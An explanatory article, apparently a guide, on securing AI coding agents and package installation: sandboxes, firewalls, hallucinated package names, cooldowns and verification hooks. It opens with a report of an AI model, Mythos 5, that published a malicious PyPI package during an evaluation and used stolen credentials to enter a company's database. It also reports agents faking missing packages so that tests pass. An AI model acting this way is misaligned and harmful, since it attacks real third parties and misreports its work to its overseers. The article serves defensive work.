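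The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent back the company's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. The model was preparing another package when the session ran out of time.

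Early on, Mythos 5 considered that the internet might be real, and wrote that in that case publishing the package would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It later persuaded itself that everything was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

### Anthropic's two explanations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described this and two other break-ins. Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The models had received false information and were arguably reasonable to think that the targets were part of the exercise.

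Anthropic later revised this judgement, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. It now attributes the PyPI case to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It also now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that were deliberately testing new packages. If so, the harm was smaller than it first seemed, but Mythos 5 had no control over who installed its package.

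In one of several experiments behind the revised account, researchers showed each result from the session, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly said that a result came from a real system after only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the moment when the model chose its plan. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. When they told it directly that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, it never continued by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

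A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. This matters for anyone who relies on written rules, because a rule at the top of an instruction file may be hundreds of steps back by the time it applies.

Anthropic then simulated the situation and counted the runs in which each model did something severely harmful, such as planting malware or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

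These percentages come from runs in which an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so they don't predict how often an agent will attack someone in normal use. Nobody knows how often real work creates similar conditions. The models caused severe harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings or the people in them were fake. The newer models did so in almost a third of runs, which is still worrying because the same belief was false on PyPI.

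In a second test, closer to ordinary programming, Anthropic gave the models software and data tasks that they couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The improvement is encouraging, though Anthropic is assessing its own products. It has arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the real incidents.

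Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked the model to hack anything, and says the safeguards on its public products would have helped. It also believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. That seems right, and isolation doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

### Limits and what they cost

The programmer Simon Willison has warned that attackers can steal data through an agent that has a "lethal trifecta" of abilities: seeing private data, reading text from strangers and sending information out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft. A coding agent has to read strangers' text if it handles bug reports or outside packages, so restricting the other two is usually easier.

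A sandbox keeps private data away from the agent. The usual choice is a container, which has its own files but shares the core of the operating system with the rest of the machine. A small virtual machine isolates the agent more strongly. The agent can run commands freely inside either one without touching the user's other files. A sandbox takes some setting up, though, and the agent loses access to things that might have helped, such as a related project or special hardware. A sandbox is also much less useful if it contains valuable credentials. The security company that Mythos 5 broke into was running the package in a sandbox, but the package could still reach the company's credentials.

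A firewall limits where the agent can send information. Vyskočil and colleagues recommend blocking every address by default and allowing only those the task needs. This is probably the most annoying limit for users, because the agent can't look up an error message or try a new package without asking. Each allowed address also needs some thought, because malware can send stolen data there. The Nx malware used GitHub, which many developers would allow.

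The agent may still need credentials, at least for the company that runs its model. Vyskočil and colleagues keep credentials in a vault outside the sandbox. A small program adds the real key to each request as it leaves, so the agent never sees the key and can't leak it. The agent could still misuse the key through that program, so each credential should cover one job and expire soon. This takes more work to set up, and a long task may stop when its credential expires.

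Requiring human approval for everything is the most time-consuming limit. If an agent runs 400 commands a day and a person needs 15 seconds to judge each one, approval takes 100 minutes a day, and Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers to give up and allow everything. Lists of forbidden commands don't solve this, because an agent can often get the same result with a different command. It is better to let the agent work freely in the sandbox and require human approval only for actions that affect other people, such as publishing.

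Some harnesses use a second AI to approve or refuse actions. Anthropic estimates that its version would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI case, but only 7% in one of the other incidents. A second AI is therefore useful alongside a firewall, but can't replace one.

Vyskočil and colleagues have built these protections into a free program called Terok, which also gives the agent a separate copy of the project's repository. The agent saves its work there, and a person decides what to pass on to the real repository. They describe the design but don't measure how many attacks it stops, and they assume the sandbox has no flaws.

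### Permissions for an agent that fixes bugs

The maintainer of the date package wants an agent that can fix bugs but can't release anything. The following permissions would be a sensible start.

| Action | Allowed? | What enforces it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project's code and bug reports | Yes | The sandbox contains copies | Someone has to keep the copies up to date |
| Read email, other projects or saved passwords | No | They aren't in the sandbox | The agent can't learn from related work |
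| Change code and tests | Yes, in a separate repository | Its credential works only there and expires after a day | A person has to review the result and pass it on |
| Change build scripts, dependencies, skills or instruction files | Proposals only | The separate repository holds these changes for a second review | Some fixes take longer |
| Run commands and tests | Yes, without asking | The sandbox limits what they can reach | Tests that need other systems won't work |
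| Install packages | Only exact versions from the lockfile | A local store holds those versions | Trying a new package requires a request |
| Use the internet | Only to reach the model | The firewall blocks everything else | A person has to supply any missing documentation |
| Merge changes into the real project | No | It has no credential for that repository | Finished fixes wait for the maintainer |
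| Publish to npm | No | It has no npm login and can't start the release pipeline | Releases wait for the maintainer |

The maintainer should test these limits before relying on them, since Anthropic wrote in its prompt that there was no internet access when there was. From inside the sandbox, they should try to open an outside website, read a file in the home folder and push a change to the real repository. All three attempts should fail. They should repeat the test after every update to the harness.

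Suppose a bug report about 29 February also contains a hidden instruction to send the npm credential to an attacker and publish a new version. An agent that obeys will fail, because the sandbox contains no credential, the firewall blocks the attacker's address, and npm rejects uploads without a credential. The agent can still write a backdoor into the fix, so the maintainer has to review it like a patch from any unknown contributor.

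The maintainer also has to be careful about where to do that review. Running the agent's tests on the laptop would give the agent's code all the access the sandbox had blocked, and after the attack on `durabletask`, even opening the folder in an editor isn't necessarily safe. The maintainer should read the changes on a web page first, then run the tests in a new sandbox with no credentials.

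## Checking packages before an agent installs them

An agent that can install only what is already in the lockfile can fix bugs in the date package, but it can't build much that is new. Suppose the developer of the booking page asks an agent to let visitors add a booking to their calendars. The agent will probably try to install a package that writes calendar files. Before it does, a person or a program should check that the package exists, that it is the one the developer needs, and that this version is safe. All three checks are necessary because an impostor's package would pass the first, and the right package may have a version with a known flaw.

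### Packages that models invent

A language model produces a package name as it produces any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next, so it sometimes produces a name that sounds right but belongs to no package. Researchers call this package hallucination. If nobody owns the name, the installation fails and does no harm. But anyone can register an unused name on npm or PyPI, so an attacker can collect names that models tend to invent and publish malware under them, which is called slopsquatting. Once the attacker has registered the name, checking that the package exists no longer helps.

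The best-known measurements of how often models name packages that don't exist are now mainly of historical interest. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five newer models the same programming questions in April 2026 and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries in November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions referred to packages that did not exist. The only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did no worse than the commercial ones.

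Researchers can easily overcount invented packages. In Python, the name used to import a package can differ from the name used to install it. For example, programs import `sklearn`, but the package is `scikit-learn`. Churilov at first counted many correct imports of this kind as inventions. Removing them and some other errors lowered every model's rate of invented packages by about a fifth. Djire (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that earlier methods also miscounted some modules that come with the programming language.

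None of Churilov's five models is among the leading ones now, and they answered without looking anything up. An agent that can search the registry should invent fewer names, though Churilov didn't test this. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) provide a little evidence for it in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. They gave agents a project that used a package called Celery but didn't say what to install, and all seven models worked out the right name in every run. But looking things up doesn't always help. When Djire fetched relevant information for models before they answered, they invented names less often in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language.

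Different models often invent the same package names. All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers can't register some of the 104, because the registries reserve or prohibit certain names. Churilov estimates that a search on this scale costs about $1,160.

So far, few people seem to be registering these names. Churilov's models invented 2,282 in all, and people registered 25 within about six months. At least one of the 25 contained malware, and Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others. The list of 104 shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, but people registered only one of them, which is too few to show whether publishing the list had any effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed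 it.

### The right name from the right place

In late June 2026, one publisher put at least seven packages on npm that imitated tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. OpenSourceMalware's *Cybersecurity Startup Publishes Infostealers to NPM* reports that their installation scripts collected information about victims' Git, remote-login and cloud identities. The packages had about 20,000 downloads. A check for invented package names would have let them through, because they all existed on npm.

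Bagmar and Saraf tested how well agents notice such problems. They made small Python projects with one problem in each, usually in the setup instructions or the list of dependencies. They then asked agents to set the projects up, without mentioning security. They tried nine combinations of model and harness, and counted a problem as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing anything. Adding up their results for all nine combinations gives these totals:

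| Problem in the project | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling of a package's name | 268 of 270 |
| A plausible alternative spelling | 217 of 270 |
| An error message that recommends an unrelated package | 90 of 90 |
| Instructions to use an unofficial registry on the internet | 30 of 90 |
| An unofficial registry mentioned only in the dependency list | 25 of 90 |
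| A version with a published vulnerability | 0 of 270 |

Agents were good at noticing wrong package names but bad at noticing wrong sources. Bagmar and Saraf suspect the models' training data is the cause, since security warnings often list misspelled names, while many companies have good reasons to use an extra registry. More than half of the failures on alternative spellings came from one harness, Cursor, which installed the wrong package in 28 of 30 runs.

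The same model could also perform very differently in another harness. Claude Opus 4.8 caught an unofficial registry on the local machine in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught an unofficial registry on the internet in none of 10 runs in Claude Code, but in all 10 in Copilot. A claim that a model notices such attacks is therefore of little use unless it specifies the harness.

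An agent may also write its own substitute when it can't get the right package. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) gave agents projects that needed a package they had no credentials to download. The agents could make the tests pass only by writing a replacement or changing the tests. One of the harnesses, SetupX, sometimes reported success after an agent had faked the missing package. An agent should therefore have to stop and ask a person when a check refuses a package, and passing tests are not enough to show that it asked.

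### Versions with known flaws

In January 2026, Singla, Çakar and colleagues compared the dependencies that agents and people choose in real projects (*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*). They examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests to 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. For each added or updated package, they checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability already public when the pull request arrived.

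| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Fixes minus new vulnerable versions | −98 | +1,316 |

In 87% of the agents' bad choices, a safe version was already available. The agents' bad choices were also harder to fix, because 37% required an upgrade to a new major version, compared with 13% of people's. Such upgrades may break existing code.

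Agents look much worse in the last row than in the second, mostly because people fixed 1,149 more vulnerabilities than agents did. Agents introduced only 265 more than people. People may simply have done more of the security updates. Singla and colleagues say they don't know whether the two groups had similar tasks. The tasks probably differed, since the human pull requests added or updated about six packages each on average, and the agents' about one. The comparison also predates the newest models. It is decent evidence that agents choose vulnerable versions when they could avoid them, but weak evidence that an agent would do worse than a person given the same job.

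In Bagmar and Saraf's experiment, every agent installed the vulnerable version every time. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability in 28 of 30 runs, but only after installing the package. A warning after installation is still useful for an accidental flaw, because the developer can change the version before anyone exploits it, but it is much less useful for malware, which may have already run.

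Telling agents to be careful worked only when the instruction named the right danger. Instructions to be suspicious of sources had no effect on whether agents accepted vulnerable versions. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to check versions against known vulnerabilities, it refused a vulnerable version in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10.

Package managers can report vulnerabilities, but the agent may not tell the user about them. npm prints a vulnerability report after installing. In a test with 20 vulnerable npm packages, Opus 4.8 told the user about all 20, while GPT-5.5 mentioned only one. *This week in package management* (2026) notes that uv, a package manager for Python, has a trial command, `uv audit`, that scans dependencies. A separate command helps only if somebody remembers to run it or a program runs it automatically.

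### Signatures that agents don't check

A project can publish signatures, attestations and SBOMs to help users check its software. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested whether agents look at them. Shan chose six real research projects, three for supercomputers and three for quantum computing, and made nine versions of each. One version had no added security information. Five others had a signature, an attestation, an SBOM, a list of the project's official channels, or all four. In two more, the signature or attestation came from the wrong signer, and in the last, the project's descriptions of itself contradicted each other.

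Shan then asked agents to install the software in 1,920 trials, having registered the plan in advance. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, the cheap Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and a small open model running on a laptop. Shan counted the agents' actions using records of the files they opened and the commands they ran, which are more reliable than the agents' own descriptions.

In 9 of the 1,920 trials (0.5%), the agent opened some of this security information before deciding whether to install. The agent was Sonnet 5 in all nine. No agent ran a command to verify anything, so forged signatures were no more likely than genuine ones to stop an installation.

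A smaller set of trials covered three more capable models. Kimi K2.6 opened a file of this kind in 1 of 72 trials, GPT-5.6 in none of 72 and Claude Fable 5 in none of 50, even though Fable 5 cost about $1 per trial, ten times as much as Sonnet 5. But 50 trials are too few to rule out a rate as high as 7%, and newer models have come out since.

The experiment also covered only six research projects, which can't represent all software, and its setup differed from ordinary work. The agents installed from a local copy of the source instead of requesting a package by name from a registry. They had no internet access, so they couldn't consult a public transparency log, and most of the installations failed because other packages were missing. In half of the main trials the agent had to ask for approval, but a script automatically approved every request. Shan also didn't compare the agents with people,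 who may well ignore these files too. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that an agent will check a signature just because a project has published one.

### Checks that don't depend on the model

Asking the model to be careful is a weak defence. In the replays of the PyPI incident, even a direct reminder to stay within the task lost much of its effect within three steps. An ordinary program does the same check every time, however long the task has been running. This program can be part of the package manager, or it can be a hook, a small program that the harness runs before an action and that can block it.

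Bagmar and Saraf wrote a hook of about 400 lines that examines each `pip install` command before it runs. It checks the package's name, age and source, and looks up the version in a vulnerability database. It stopped 10 of the 11 problems they tried it on, but they had designed it for those problems, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle new ones. It missed the error message that recommended an unrelated package, a problem every agent had caught.

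No single check covers everything:

| Check | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile | Unexpected changes between installations | A bad version that is already in the lockfile |
| List of approved packages | Invented names and impostors | A malicious new release of an approved package |
| Signature policy | A file that didn't come from the project's usual pipeline | Malware from a hijacked pipeline |
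| Blocked installation scripts | Malware that runs during installation | Malware that runs when a program uses the package |
| Vulnerability or malware database | Versions that somebody has already reported | New attacks and undiscovered flaws |
| Bagmar and Saraf's hook | Misspelled names, unofficial registries and vulnerable versions | Commands that install packages without naming them |
| YUL, described below | Nonexistent packages and outdated versions | Impostors, and malicious new releases |

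A lockfile works only if the agent can't change it unnoticed. The agent should therefore use `npm ci`, not `npm install`, for routine installations. A person should review any change to the lockfile, including changes to transitive dependencies.

A signature policy could require every release to have an attestation naming the expected repository, workflow and branch. Many packages have no attestation, so applying this rule to every package would block a lot of good software. A milder rule is to stop the installation when a package that used trusted publishing releases a version without it. GitHub says people already treat such a change as a sign that an attacker may have stolen credentials. Neither rule would have stopped the TanStack attack, and the milder one would also have missed the malicious Red Hat packages, which had valid provenance according to Boost Security.

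### Which packages may run code during installation

npm 12 blocks installation scripts by default, and each approval normally covers one exact version, so a new release needs a new decision, as *Install script allowlists* (2026) explains. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes a related change, under which npm no longer fetches dependencies directly from Git repositories by default. Such a dependency could previously run code even if the user had turned scripts off.

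The rule can break packages that depend on their scripts. npm skips unapproved scripts silently, so an agent may only find out later that something is broken. The command that approves one package can also approve all of them at once, and an agent trying to repair a failed build may well choose that option. The list of allowed scripts should therefore be among the files that an agent can propose changes to but can't change on its own.

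Other package managers have different rules for running packages' code. pnpm and Bun, which also install JavaScript packages, block scripts by default. pip, Python's standard installer, has no list of packages that may run code, but it can refuse every package that needs building on the user's machine. Rust's package manager runs dependencies' build scripts and gives users no way to turn them off. Go doesn't normally run downloaded code during installation.

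Blocking scripts also can't stop malware that waits until later. The malicious versions of Microsoft Agent Framework, for example, didn't need an installation script.

### YUL and the newest version

A model may recommend an old version of a package because that was the newest one in its training data. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested this with 60 programming tasks in six package systems. The tasks asked for a feature without mentioning any package. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs where it used the expected package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%.

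Much of this came from GitHub Actions, the components that projects use in their build pipelines, where both models chose outdated versions every time. Without those tasks, the rates were about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. In the npm and PyPI tasks, neither model chose an outdated version, mostly because they used commands that look up the newest version.

YUL is a hook that checks what the agent is about to write in a project's list of dependencies:

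1. The agent tries to add a package, or runs a command that would add one.
2. YUL looks the package up in its registry before the change takes effect.
3. If the package doesn't exist, or the agent's choice excludes the newest version, YUL blocks the change and explains what to fix.
4. The agent tries again, and YUL checks the new attempt too.

With YUL, Opus ended up with the newest version in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first chosen an old one, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. For GitHub Actions, YUL recommends an exact commit instead of a version label, which is an improvement in itself because a component's owner can move a label to different code.

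DeepSeek sometimes treated YUL's message as a possible prompt injection because it recommended versions the model didn't recognize. In two runs, it kept the old version for this reason. Opus did not, because Claude Code instructs it to treat hook messages as coming from the user. This makes the hook more effective, but it also lets anyone who can alter the hook give the agent instructions.

An outdated version is not necessarily vulnerable, and some projects need an old version to stay compatible with other software. If the newest release is malicious, YUL's rule will also reject the good version before it and recommend the malicious one. The rule therefore conflicts with a cooldown, which makes users wait before installing a new release. It would be safer to require the newest version that has passed the cooldown and has no known vulnerability.

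### Approving the calendar package

The developer of the booking page could handle the agent's request for a calendar package like this:

1. **Make the agent ask.** It proposes a name, a version and a reason, but it can't install anything new by itself. The developer first considers whether an existing dependency, or a few lines of code, would do the job.
2. **Look up the name automatically.** A program checks the official registry. It refuses names that don't exist and warns about packages that are very new or have names close to much more popular ones.
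3. **Confirm that it is the right package.** The developer finds the project's own website or repository without using a link from the agent, and checks which package name it gives.
4. **Check the version and everything it brings along.** A program looks up the package and its transitive dependencies in a vulnerability database, and compares any attestation with the repository the developer found.
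5. **Install it in a sandbox with scripts blocked.** If the package needs a script, the developer reads it and approves that version only.
6. **Save the result in the lockfile.** The developer reviews the new entries.

This might take ten minutes, which is reasonable for a package the booking page may use for years. It would be far too slow for every installation, but most installations repeat earlier choices and need only the automatic checks.

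### What a filter does for a thousand machines

Suppose a company has 1,000 developer machines, and AI agents install 350 packages a month on each. That makes 350,000 installations a month. If one in 100,000 is bad, the company can expect 3.5 bad installations a month. A filter that catches 90% of them reduces this to 0.35.

If bad installations happen independently, the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number.

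| | No filter | Filter that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected bad installations in a month | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| Chance of at least one in a month | 97% | 30% |
| Expected bad installations in a year | 42 | 4.2 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | Almost 100% | 98.5% |

The filter is well worth having because it prevents about 38 bad installations a year, but the company will almost certainly still have at least one. To get the yearly chance of that below 10%, the filter would have to catch about 99.75% of bad installations. The company therefore also has to limit what a bad package can reach, by keeping valuable credentials off the machines where agents install packages.

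The one in 100,000 is a guess. The 350 is Bloom Security's estimate and is probably too high for most machines. Adebayo reports that Bloom found only about 70 installations a month on a typical computer. He also reports two to three direct installations a day on developers' machines, or 60 to 90 a month. At 75 a month, the company could expect 9 bad installations a year without the filter and 0.9 with it, which would still leave a 59% chance of at least one in a year.

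Bagmar and Saraf's checks of names and sources also wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages, or 0.5%. If a filter blocked 0.5% of good installations, the company would have about 1,750 false alarms a month, compared with about three bad packages caught. Many of those alarms would be for the same few packages, and a person would have to clear each package only once. A shared company store makes this easier, because the company can check each version when it enters the store instead of on every machine.

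Bad installations also tend to come in groups. All 42 in a year might come from one malicious release that agents on 42 machines install on the same afternoon. A filter that recognises nine such releases in ten would prevent all 42 in most years, but none in a year when it misses the release.

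## Deciding when to update and what to do after a bad release

A new version of the date package came out this morning, and the booking page still runs the old one. If an attacker published the new version, installing it today could let them steal every password on the developer's laptop. If the new version fixes a security hole, waiting leaves the hole open, and attackers can compare the two versions to find it.

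For years the usual advice was to update quickly, because old packages accumulate known flaws. Robinson and colleagues found that 21.6% of about 1.08 million npm packages had at least one known vulnerability somewhere in their dependencies. But updating quickly has become risky too, because a new release may contain malware. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations it studied used at least one package version within a day of its release. How long to wait depends on how quickly people find malware in new releases and how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities in old ones.

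### How scanners find malicious releases

GitHub explains that for a registry as large as npm, a false-alarm rate of just 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. Suppose 300 of npm's 30,000 daily packages are malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would produce 285 correct alerts and 297 false ones. At five minutes each, checking all 582 alerts would take more than 48 hours of work every day. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the false alerts to about 30.

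Getting the rate that low is hard because malicious and harmless packages use the same functions. For example, a command that starts a build script can also give an attacker control of the machine. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. Individual detectors caught 44% to 98.7% of the malware, and 50% to 99.9% of their alerts were correct. Nearly half of the test packages were malicious. Malware is much rarer on a real registry, so a larger share of the alerts there would be false.

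Two of the detectors used the same language model. One had it judge the code alone, while the other first gave it reports of known malware for comparison and caught 49 percentage points more of the malware. Most of the malware was also easy to examine, since 80.3% used no evasion techniques. Attackers may try harder to evade detection once scanning improves.

*One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a malware scanner that its developers set to a 0.1% false-alarm rate for PyPI. Over 37 days, it scanned 91,949 packages and averaged about 2.5 malicious packages found and two false alarms a day. One person could easily check that many alerts, though a setting this strict presumably misses more malware than a looser one.

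Security companies scan the registries too, partly because finding an attack first is good advertising. Users often learn of these discoveries through advisories, which are public notices that name the bad versions. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the company's database gained over 6,500 npm malware advisories in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day. Attackers publish far more malicious packages than that on npm, hundreds each day. The two figures may count different things, but a package without an advisory isn't necessarily safe. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) describes eight malicious packages, some of which the advisories didn't cover.

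### LiteLLM and axios

LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program use language models from many companies, suffered a supply chain attack on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026). Attackers had put two malicious versions on PyPI, and these collected credentials from the machines that installed them. The versions were gone within hours. *Dependency cooldowns* tentatively traces the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a tool that many projects use to look for security flaws.

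GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes a victim whose coding agent decided to update the lockfile of a machine-learning experiment that used LiteLLM. The update alone downloaded and ran the malware. The victim's security team didn't monitor the experiment, and people discovered the infection only because the machine was unusually busy.

The axios attack followed a week later. The attacker released bad versions on both the current and the older line of axios within 39 minutes, so projects that had stayed on the older line were exposed too.

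### Waiting a few days

In November 2025 the security engineer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns (waiting periods for new releases) by examining ten supply chain attacks. In eight of them, less than a week passed between the malicious release and its discovery or removal, so a seven-day cooldown would have protected users.

Ten well-known attacks are a small sample, but a larger one gives a similar result. *A Difference Without a Distinction* reconstructed 41 malicious releases that attackers published with stolen credentials between 2018 and 2026. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day cooldown 40. Both samples leave out attacks that nobody has discovered, so they make cooldowns look somewhat better than they are.

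Package managers have adopted cooldowns quickly. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) found that more tools added cooldowns than any other new feature between May and early September. Python's pip can now ignore releases younger than a chosen number of days. *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Rust's package manager will soon offer an optional cooldown.

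pnpm has had a one-day cooldown by default since version 11, but it still installs a newer release if no older one fits the project's requirements. If users set the delay themselves, pnpm applies it without this exception. Some older versions of pnpm silently ignored the setting, so it is worth testing a cooldown by requesting a package released that day.

Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool, waits three days by default before proposing routine updates, though projects can change or turn off this wait, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). GitHub's main example is a September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and other npm packages with more than two billion combined weekly downloads. The bad versions were public for about two hours, plenty of time for an automatic tool to propose them.

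Few projects had chosen to delay updates before this became the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had set a cooldown, most often of seven days. Forty-three did so in response to a warning from an automatic security checker. None of the 135 gave up cooldowns entirely, which suggests that the delay was tolerable. Tanaka and colleagues point out that the popularity of seven days doesn't make it the best choice.

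Dependabot's cooldown applies only to its own proposals. A developer or agent who runs `npm install` can still get a release published ten minutes ago, unless the package manager has a cooldown too. A company can enforce one for everyone by sending all downloads through its own server. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes such a server, which refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days. All the ones Jurković looked at were ordinary releases.

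### Working out the delay

The expected harm from waiting *d* days before each update is

*A* × *S*(*d*) + *V* × *h* × *d*.

The first part is the risk from malicious releases, and the second is the risk from installing security fixes late. Harm here means the number of successful attacks per year. The values below are for a program that would otherwise install every update immediately.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Where it comes from |
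|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | Malicious releases a year among the program's dependencies | 0.5 | Assumed |
| *S*(0) | Share still undetected at release | 100% | By definition |
| *S*(3) and *S*(7) | Share still undetected after three or seven days | 2.4% | 1 of the 41 reconstructed releases |
| *V* | Security fixes a year that a cooldown would delay | 20 | Assumed |
| *h* | Daily chance that someone uses one of those unfixed flaws against the program | 0.1% | Assumed |

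*S*(3) and *S*(7) are the same because every release with a known removal time was gone within two and a half days. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown, so it counts as undetected here. For a three-day wait, the expected harm is

0.5 × 0.024 + 20 × 0.001 × 3 = 0.012 + 0.06 = 0.072,

or about one successful attack every 14 years. With no wait it is 0.5, or one every two years.

Exempting security fixes from the cooldown removes the second part of the formula, provided that somebody labels each fix correctly and the program installs it at once. But a malicious release that passes for a security fix also skips the cooldown. The last column assumes that this happens with 10% of malicious releases.

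| Delay | No exemption | Perfect exemption | Exemption that 10% of malicious releases slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 days | 0.072 | 0.012 | 0.061 |
| 7 days | 0.152 | 0.012 | 0.061 |

With these values, any of the cooldowns is much better than none. Most of the reduction comes from the first day, since a one-day cooldown without an exemption already brings the total down to 0.081. Extending the cooldown from three days to seven adds risk if security fixes also have to wait, and has no benefit if they don't.

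A less favourable estimate of *S* changes this a little. In a census of 4,229 malicious npm versions, *A Difference Without a Distinction* found that 24% had no advisory after one day, 17% after seven and 10% after thirty. Some of these versions were probably offline before their advisory appeared, so the percentages likely overstate how many were still dangerous. If *S*(7) is 17% and we assume *S*(3) is 20%, three days has the lower total without an exemption, at 0.16 against 0.225 for seven. With a perfect exemption, seven days is slightly better, at 0.085 against 0.10.

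The formula gives both kinds of attack equal weight, but one may do more harm than the other. Malware on a developer's laptop can steal credentials for everything the developer works on, while many flaws affect only one program. A program that faces the internet has a higher *h* than one that runs offline. Someone who updates by hand once a month already misses most malicious releases, so a cooldown helps them much less than it helps an automatic tool or an agent.

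### Objections to waiting

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait to update depend on others to install a bad release first and get hacked. Woodruff replied in an online discussion of the essay, posted by carlana, that people who wait mostly depend on security companies, which look for malware because they profit from finding it. The LiteLLM malware had victims, but scanners found it without relying on them.

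That is a good answer to the worry that cooldowns would stop working if everybody used them, but it doesn't make the arrangement fair. If the victims weren't needed, they suffered for nothing, and the people most likely to install a release on its first day are those who have never heard of cooldowns.

Patient attackers are a bigger problem, because an attacker who expects a three-day wait can write malware that does nothing for a week. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a PyPI package that was downloaded 37,100 times and stole cloud credentials from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024. No practical cooldown would have helped against it. The backdoored version of xz was also public for about five weeks before Andres Freund found the backdoor.

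Waiting increases an attacker's risk of discovery, because the malicious code is public while it lies dormant and the owner of a stolen account has more time to notice an unexpected release. Still, the 2.4% in the calculation comes from attackers who had little reason to wait, and it will probably rise as cooldowns spread. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* calls time a weak proxy for trust. Sonatype sells a competing product, but it is right that a release doesn't become safe by getting older.

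According to *Dependency cooldowns*, the Trivy attackers overwrote existing versions, so a rule that checks only a version's age might let the altered code through. Trent (2026) explains in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* that PyPI has since frozen older releases, which makes it harder to add a bad file to a version that has already passed its cooldown.

Attackers can exploit exemptions from a cooldown by describing a malicious release as an emergency fix, or by reporting a vulnerability in the good version so that automatic tools replace it. Before a release skips the cooldown, somebody should confirm the flaw from a source that the release's publisher doesn't control, and read what changed between the two versions. They should then exempt only that version, not future releases of the package.

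### Holding releases at the registry

The free-rider essay proposes that registries hold every release in an upload queue for a few days before anyone can install it. During that time, scanners would examine the release, and the registry would tell all the maintainers that it was waiting. Debian already does something similar by making packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing version. A queue would protect everyone, including someone who runs `pip install` on a laptop with no cooldown.

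Woodruff agrees that a queue is the more correct design, but thinks it would be much harder to introduce. The registry would need staff and clear rules to decide which urgent fixes may skip the queue. If the publishers of 1% of npm's daily packages asked for an exception, the registry would have to make 300 decisions a day. npm's staged publishing is a partial substitute, but it is optional and sets no minimum wait.

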